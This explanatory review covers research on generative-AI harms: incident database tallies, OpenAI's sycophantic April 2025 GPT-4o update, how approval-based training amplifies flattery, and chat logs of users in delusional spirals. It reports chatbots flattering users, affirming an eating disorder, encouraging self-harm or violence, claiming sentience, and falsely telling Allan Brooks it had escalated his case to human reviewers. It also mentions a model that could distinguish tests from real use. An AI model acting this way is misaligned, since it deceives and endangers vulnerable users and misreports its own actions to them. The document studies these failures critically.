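The most common failure by far was malicious use (198 incidents), such as fraud or disinformation. Undisclosed or unwelcome use came up 80 times, for example when a publisher replaced human artists or a student cheated. Improper use came up 23 times. In another 7 cases, people disputed whether anyone had used AI, such as when a teacher wrongly accused a student. Outside the use category, the most common failures were problems with how developers collected and used data (86) and hallucination (56).

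Li and colleagues write that the "overwhelming majority" of incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system, though they show this in a chart and give no percentage. Malicious and undisclosed use caused most of the harm to these non-users. Hallucination by the system was the most common cause of harm to users.

The 60% figure includes more than interaction harm. When a criminal makes a fake video of a company executive to steal money, the harm comes from use but does not depend on how the model and the criminal affect each other. Subtracting the 198 malicious incidents from the 301 leaves 103, or 21% of the total, in which the only failures of use were non-malicious. Many of these, such as the replacement of artists, also do not involve an exchange that gradually changes the user.

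The study does establish how often reported harm falls on non-users. Li and colleagues argue that this pattern weakens a common check on risky products. People who choose a product usually bear some of its risk, which gives them a reason to be careful, but here users get most of the benefit while non-users bear much of the harm. Non-users often have no quick way to seek redress, and developers have little incentive to test for harms to them.

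The paper's incident counts give less support to Li and colleagues' call for public education about AI. Education could help people like the two lawyers, but improper use contributed to fewer than 5% of the incidents, and fraudsters already know what the tools can do. Education could still help people recognise scams. For fraud and fake images, the paper also recommends records of where a file came from and software that detects synthetic content, which would reach people who never use a chatbot.

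### The kinds of harm

Seven of the 12 categories cover most of the ways in which generative AI can hurt users and the people around them.

| Kind of harm | Times coded | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68), filling information sources with poor material (10) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of other people's trust (58), defamation (22) |
| Representational, including toxic content | 71 | Toxic content (48), stereotyping (12), systems that work worse for some groups (10) |
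| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46), harassment or intimidation (12), emotional distress (5) |
| Financial | 62 | Lost money or earnings (52), damage to business operations (6) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks (11), denying people a say over their data (11), disclosure of private information (10) |
| Physical | 9 | Death (5), injury (2), self-harm (1) |

The counts do not measure severity. Physical harm is the rarest kind in the table, but more than half of its cases involved a death. Most psychological harms came from sexualised images of real people, so those harmed were again mostly non-users.

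The largest category was "autonomy", with 178 entries. Of these, 108 were impersonation or identity theft, 69 were the loss of rights over creative work or a person's likeness, and only one was a loss of independence, the usual meaning of the word. The remaining categories were political and economic harm (106), harm to society and culture (80), harm to human rights and civil liberties (14), and environmental harm (2).

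Some earlier taxonomies also drew on incident reports, and others on reviews of research. In 2021, Laura Weidinger, who later led the work on DeepMind's three layers, and colleagues published a taxonomy that included a category called "human-computer interaction harms". It covered risks particular to conversational systems, such as users trusting a humanlike chatbot too much or a chatbot manipulating them. In 2023, Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 works on algorithmic systems of every kind. They distinguished representational harms from allocative harms, which deprive people of money or opportunities, and included harms between people and harms to society.

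Li and colleagues have no category matching the 2021 one, because they record the damage separately from how it came about. The problems in the 2021 category are spread among their 41 harms and rarely appear. They coded coercion or manipulation four times, overreliance once and addiction once. Either the problems that worried researchers in 2021 seldom happen, or incident databases are bad at capturing them.

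### What incident databases miss

The databases probably miss gradual harms, because both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it is "sudden". Neither definition covers a student who slowly loses the ability to write without help, or someone who sees less and less of their friends. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that slow harms such as lost critical thinking, addiction and isolation may fall largely on users, which would change the balance of harm between users and non-users.

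Journalists also choose what to cover. They are more likely to report on an impersonated celebrity than on an employee who secretly relies on a chatbot at work and has reason to keep quiet about it. MIT, which runs a tracker based on the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting inevitably brings some sampling bias. Companies themselves report little. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked 1,901 incidents against companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that protects investors, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) adds that incident data is not a complete count of the problems that organisations find and fix privately.

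The number of reports of a harm equals the number of cases multiplied by the share reported. Li and colleagues coded impersonation 108 times and overreliance once. If a case of impersonation were 1,000 times as likely to be reported as a case of overreliance, overreliance would be about nine times as common as impersonation (1,000 ÷ 108). Nobody knows the reporting rates, so the counts are not enough to determine which harm is more common.

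Trends in reported incidents have the same weakness. TIME reported in January 2026 that the AI Incident Database had shown a rise during 2025 in incidents of "computer human interaction", including delusions linked to chatbots. The harm may have become more common, or journalists and families may have learned to recognise it.

Incident reports can show that a harm is possible and how it can happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a lawyer's unchecked research can cause a client to lose a motion. But the reports seldom allow firm conclusions about cause, and Li and colleagues describe the links they found between failures and harms as correlations.

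### The claim that most harm arises in interaction

*Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) states that risks in human-AI interaction "account for most real-world AI harms" but that safety evaluations neglect them. It puts the share at 69%, a figure from a study De Miguel Velázquez published with three colleagues in 2024. They used an LLM to classify 639 incident reports by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. The reports covered many kinds of AI, not only generative models.

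Li and colleagues' results differ sharply from those of the 2024 study, in which most incidents harmed the person interacting with the system and most of the harm was not malicious. They think this is because generative AI does harm in different ways from older AI. The mix of incidents has changed. According to TIME, driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023, and deepfake videos have since outnumbered all three combined. But the two teams also used different categories, and one used an LLM to code incidents while the other coded them by hand, so some of the difference may come from method.

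A more recent count puts human interaction at about 25%, in contrast to the 69%. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their matched incidents by DeepMind's three layers and placed 1,107 at the capability layer, 472 in human interaction and 315 at the systemic layer. Their sample is also strongly skewed, because it includes only companies that file with the SEC and so leaves out OpenAI. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents they began with but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because reports of malicious use often name no company.

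The share also depends on how coders treat incidents with causes at more than one layer. In the Colorado lawyer's case, ChatGPT invented court cases, a failure at the capability layer, and the lawyer didn't check them, a failure at the human interaction layer. Li and colleagues could record both failures, but coders must choose between them if their scheme allows only one layer per incident. Allmendinger and colleagues used two LLMs as coders, which agreed less on the layer (kappa 0.73 to 0.80) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90).

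Interaction therefore accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of reported incidents, depending on the sample and the rules. None of these studies can support a claim about most real-world harm. De Miguel Velázquez's other claim, that evaluations neglect interaction, has better support. However, her figure of less than 10% "in 2024" comes from the DeepMind survey, which ended in October 2023.

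### Practitioners' assumptions

De Miguel Velázquez offers an explanation for the neglect. While teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation, she noticed that some practitioners worried mainly about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others worried about overreliance and bias. She argues that people's understanding of harm depends on their own experience, their employer's norms and what they read in the media. Checklists and impact assessments, the usual tools for anticipating harm, are designed as if everyone who fills them in understands it in the same way. An engineer who thinks of harm as a technical failure will look for technical failures. Her paper is a plan for a survey and interviews and has no results yet, so this remains a hypothesis.

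A later study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), gives it some indirect support. The researchers asked 202 workers and 197 AI developers what an AI system should be like for particular tasks. For analysing employment data, human resources workers wanted a system that could explain its decisions, while developers gave more weight to speed. The researchers connect this difference to Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, which dismissed people largely on punctuality and made no allowance for traffic or weather. A developer who cares most about speed could test such a system thoroughly without checking whether a manager can understand why it dismissed someone.

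The researchers attribute 84% of 214 workplace incidents to systems with traits that workers did not want, and trace about three quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers' preferences. Both figures are probably too high. In the most common mismatch, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", which describes almost any system that gives a wrong answer. An LLM judged from news reports whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch, and the developers in the survey had not necessarily built the systems involved. The survey is good evidence that developers and workers want different things, but much weaker evidence that the difference caused the incidents.

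## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Incident databases are likely to miss the slow effects of sycophancy, but this episode is well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the update.

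Besides flattering users, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Bloomberg reported the exchange, and the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reproduces it.

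### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

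The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not describe any experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

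Before the launch, the new version generally did well on offline tests, which score a model on stored prompts. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide. Only the experts who try out each model by hand had misgivings. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

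No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work did not factor into launch decisions. The company released the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The episode complicates the case for studying users. A static test using prompts that cont
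 false or harmful claims would probably have exposed the problem before anyone used the model. The A/B test did observe real users, but its results were misleading because it recorded whether they liked the replies, not how the replies affected them.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Preference training can turn raters' mild liking for agreement into a strong habit in a model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, then analysed which features predicted the reply that raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

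Next, the model that predicts ratings, called the reward model, gives each reply a score. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the first reply's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first reply to the second. If a user states something false, and 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects the user, the agreeing reply scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

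Finally, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step mathematically. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies share another, their result reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score difference),

where β is the strength of the training. Say the original model agrees with the false claim 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. At β = 1 the rate rises to 27%, at β = 5 to 65%, and at β = 10 to 94%. The raters leaned only slightly toward agreement, but the model ends up agreeing almost always. Had they preferred the correction 60% of the time, training at β = 5 would have cut the rate to 3%.

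The same arithmetic shows how a new reward signal could make a model much more likely to agree with a false claim. Suppose the correction scores 0.5 points higher on the main signal, while agreement scores 1 point higher on a thumbs signal. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1), and at β = 10 the model agrees with the false claim 3% of the time. With 60% of the weight on the main signal, agreement scores 0.1 points higher overall, and the rate rises to 40%. These weights are invented because OpenAI's two accounts do not give the real ones.

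Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism on real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

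Sycophancy has sources other than preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Optimising against its reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Researchers also disagree about how much raters like flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. They conclude that the data do not simply teach models to flatter, but they did not train a model on these ratings, and small gaps can grow in training.

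Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share a mistake in the prompt. Prompt writers rate the replies both through ChatGPT's thumbs buttons and on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap of 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena, compared with −2.3 points in a collection from annotators in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values. This fits the conjecture but does not test it, because the collections differ in many other ways.

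Replacing human raters with an LLM would not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on each set of instructions and on a set promoting the opposite value. Models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained toward the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

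### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues, whose quarrel experiment appeared in *Science* in March 2026, also measured how common flattery was. They compared 11 models with people on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

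On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the models had to choose between two verdicts and every post had the same correct one, so choosing at random would have produced 50%. The requests for advice are a better comparison. Of the human answers that took a clear position, 39% endorsed what the user had done or planned, and the models did so far more often. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that developers have since replaced.

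The team then ran three preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post that readers had condemned, and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised the writer's actions. The third was the live-chat quarrel experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
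|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% drop in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants' letters to the other person in the dispute are closer to actual behaviour than these ratings. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery.

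All the percentages in the table compare flattery with criticism. For the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without a neutral chatbot, the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. The researchers had considered neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. They also did not establish who was at fault in the live-chat conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit's readers had already judged the writer to be in the wrong.

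The researchers chose fairly mild conflicts to spare participants distress, so the experiments do not show what sycophancy does in severe cases, such as conversations with people who have delusions.

### Why approval misleads

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering chatbot 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The flattering chatbot would have won an A/B test on these measures, and a larger test would only measure the same preference more precisely. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response in *Science* to the study, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences.

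Users cannot easily correct for the bias. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but the reply influenced them just as much. Anthropic later found a similar pattern in real use, where people gave higher ratings to conversations that risked undermining their judgement.

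After the April update, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later regret following the chatbot's advice, but it would help less when someone never learns that an apology would have saved a friendship and stays satisfied with the chatbot.

### Separating support from unwarranted agreement

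Agreement is often the right response. A person who has done nothing wrong should be told so, and someone who is grieving seldom needs a debate, so a chatbot trained to disagree would also be a poor adviser. Cheng and colleagues' tone experiment suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy without making chatbots cold. What a reply endorsed affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, but rewriting the reply in a warm, informal style made no significant difference to either.

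Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who make a chatbot warmer therefore have to check whether it also corrects users less often.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or an unverifiable personal experience. An LLM judge then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that called for correction. Strongly challenging a valid claim is a separate error. In a check on 299 replies, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 92% of the time. The method works best when someone can establish whether the user is right, which is often impossible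 in a quarrel where the chatbot has heard only one side.

*EUDAIMONIA*, the test by Huang and colleagues, starts from rules about how a chatbot should behave toward people. The team wrote them with input from psychologists, trust-and-safety practitioners and some lawyers involved in cases against AI companies. There are three principles:

- **Be upfront about not being human.** A chatbot should not fake hesitations, speak of humanity as "we", or leave users who seem to take it for a person uncorrected.
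- **Protect intimacy between people.** It should not invent a personal life, claim emotions or present itself as a replacement for human company. It should also avoid deference (going along with wrong or questionable beliefs) and flattery (praise nobody asked for).
- **Control the effects of the interaction itself.** It should not use tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage dependence beyond what the user wanted.

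These are defaults that an informed adult can override, for instance by asking for role-play. Deference and flattery are worth treating as separate faults because a chatbot can stop complimenting users and still accept everything they believe.

### Later changes and scores in 2026

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional early-testing phase and a choice of personalities. GPT-4o had scored 14.5 on OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better. GPT-5's main version scored 5.2 and its reasoning version scored 4, according to Wizwand's benchmark listing *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online fact-check, confirmed Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower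 on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1.

Reducing sycophancy can make a model too negative. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralise. It also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use. This had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, but it is a reason to be cautious about any test score.

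*EUDAIMONIA* offers a comparison from outside the companies, covering flattery, deference and the other faults in the code. Huang and colleagues tested models released up to September 2026.

| Model | Released | Checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 40% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | about 34% |
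| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

The researchers selected or rewrote the prompts to provoke faults, so the rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. They also kept only checks that GPT-4o or one of two other older models had failed, which exaggerates GPT-4o's rate relative to newer models. The improvement from Grok-3 to Grok-4.7 is more convincing, because Grok-3 was not one of those three. DeepSeek's and Qwen's open-weight models, which anyone can download, stayed at around 60%.

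Improvement has been uneven. Overall, the 26 models gave unrequested praise in 54% of the checks for it and failed 63% of the checks on disclosing that they are AI. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of the disclosure checks. More capable models don't always behave better: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra beat Grok-4.7 on a general measure of capability but broke more rules. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before replying made almost no difference.

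Personal information about the user can still make models more sycophantic. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes had this effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a paragraph about an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Tests that give the model no information about the user may therefore underestimate sycophancy in products that store information about their users.

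## The chat logs of 19 people who reported delusions

The experiments on flattery used mild quarrels, because researchers could not ethically try to give volunteers delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied severe cases by collecting the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. In a delusional spiral, a person's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over a long exchange.

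Many participants came from the Human Line Project, the support group that collects such accounts, and others had appeared in news stories. The participants supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, and the longest had 5,067. Two people supplied 48% of the messages, and five supplied only one conversation each. Where the files recorded the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for 12%.

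Several spirals began with ordinary tasks. One person asked for career advice, moved on to spiritual matters and romance, and was soon planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation, and came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. A third was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. About half the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, and about half centred on the idea that the AI was conscious or able to feel.

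### Labelling the messages with an LLM

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, or labels for behavior in a message. Eighteen cover chatbot behavior, such as claiming to be sentient or dismissing counterevidence, and ten cover user behavior, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. An LLM scored messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and the researchers counted a code as present if its score was above a cutoff.

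The researchers checked the LLM on 20 messages for each code, 10 that it had marked as matching and 10 chosen at random. Three of the paper's authors rated each of these 560 messages without seeing the LLM's answer. The LLM agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Chance alone would produce 48.9% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.566. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more (0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters), so the disagreement is partly due to the codes being hard to apply.

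The LLM mostly erred by finding too many matches. It found 116 that the majority rejected and missed only 8 that the majority accepted. Among the randomly chosen messages, it found 49 matches and people found 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, though some codes are much more reliable than others.

| What the message does | Average rate | LLM matches that people confirmed |
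|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
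| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance is not. The paper's abstract presents 15.5% and 21.2% as shares of all user and chatbot messages, but its appendix shows that they are averages of each participant's rate, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as a person with 121,415. This weighting makes a large difference for romantic interest, which chatbots expressed in 45,086 messages. That is about 23% of chatbot messages if chatbots wrote half of all messages, so a few very long logs must contain most of the romantic messages.

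Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. They counted any message that matched at least one sycophancy code, and two of those codes are very broad. One covers restating what the user said, which a good listener also does. Another covers emotional reassurance, even without praise. The 70% figure therefore includes a lot of ordinary warmth and does not measure how often chatbots agreed with something false.

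### Romance, sentience and long conversations

In 15 of the 19 logs, the user expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 19, which may include people who did so only one to four times. Fifteen is the safer figure because human raters rejected 3 of the 12 messages they checked that had been labeled as romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Jared Moore, the lead author, said in a Stanford University article (2026) that some users "think that they've found a uniquely conscious chatbot".

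Romantic messages also tended to come in longer conversations. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed).

The ratio e^β₁ compares how much conversation followed messages with and without the code, at the same relative point in a conversation. It was above 2 for messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, so conversations continued more than twice as long after them. Conversations continued more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

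This does not establish that romance kept people talking. Suppose one person has romantic conversations of 1,000 messages and another has unromantic ones of 500. Halfway through, the romantic conversations have twice as many messages left, even if romance has no effect on their length. The researchers accounted for repeated messages from the same person when calculating their margins of error, but this does not remove the effect of differences between people from the estimate. Comparing romantic and unromantic conversations by the same person would be a better test.

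Moore and colleagues nonetheless recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not claim sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. There is a good case for stopping claims of sentience even without proof that they prolong conversations, because such claims mislead users about what a chatbot is. A ban on platonic interest would be much harder to enforce. Human raters confirmed only one of the six chatbot messages that the LLM had marked as expressing it, so a filter based on the LLM's labels would mostly catch harmless friendliness.

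### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every user message that the LLM had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent. These counts are reliable, but they come from few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and two sent five or more messages about violence toward others.

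After suicidal messages, chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. They encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper's main text reports that they encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but a figure in the paper and the authors' online summary give 33.3%. The 17% seems to be the rate for discouraging violence, rounded and reported here by mistake.

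Even the 33.3% is uncertain, because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the LLM to classify the replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of 10 replies marked as encouraging violence and 3 of 10 marked as discouraging it. A match is more likely to be correct when it comes right after a violent statement, but the true rates could still be much lower or higher than reported.

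Some individual replies are less ambiguous. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he would kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who later helped Moore and colleagues find participants, talked with ChatGPT over 21 days in May 2025 and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness, according to Zeff (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

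Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It also urged him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

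When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". He asked whether this was true, and it assured him that it had manually triggered an alert. A few hours later, it said that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot send a conversation for review or see whether an automatic system has flagged it.

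Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described severe psychological effects. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm. The next reply was a general message about chatbot errors, which advised him to give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, with no better result.

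Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. Software could therefore detect much of the trouble from the text, but this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning at the time. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times report from November 2025, the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

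A developer could have found the false promise with a simple static test, by asking the model whether it can report a conversation. Adler recommends tests like this, along with giving the chatbot an accurate list of its features. But such a test would not show how the error affects someone in distress, who may stop looking for help because they believe it is coming. Another distressed user Adler mentions, who died in April 2025, thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

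### The proposed feedback loop

The logs are consistent with a feedback loop that begins when a user suggests an unlikely idea. The chatbot, which tends to agree because it was trained on approval, restates the idea in more impressive language and adds that it could change the world. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable source, although much of it is their own idea reworded, and returns with a bolder version. The chatbot's next reply depends on the conversation so far, which now includes several pages that treat the idea as true.

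Starting a new conversation should interrupt this loop, but some users found ways to keep it going. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many later conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told them that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Others devised greetings or coded messages to check whether they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

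Other people can also interrupt the loop. For example, a friend who hears about a new branch of mathematics may ask what a mathematician thinks of it. Moore and colleagues point to models of psychosis in which an exaggerated idea is more likely to become a delusion when people approve of it uncritically than when they question it. In 16 of the 19 logs, the user wrote at least five messages about feeling alone or cut off, though it is unclear from the logs whether the isolation came before or after the heavy use. Outside evidence did not always help. One user showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

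Researchers have tested parts of the loop separately. Chandra and colleagues showed in a simulation that selective agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that one bad reply makes a chatbot's next reply worse, and Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot makes people surer of themselves. Nobody has tested the complete loop in people, from ordinary belief to delusion.

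Tests with simulated conversations are a substitute, though most are short and use a different version of the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audits 56 conversations of 20 turns each. It compares chat apps such as ChatGPT with the programming interfaces that researchers normally test, because the two can behave differently. Each conversation has about 40 messages, far fewer than the longest ones in the logs. Moore's group has since developed its own test, which it presents in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) as a measure of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions.

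### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

The 19 participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. The study has no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. If a chatbot praises or reassures all its users in 65% of its messages, that rate cannot explain why these 19 developed delusions and most users do not. Labelling other heavy users' logs with the same codes would show which patterns are unusual.

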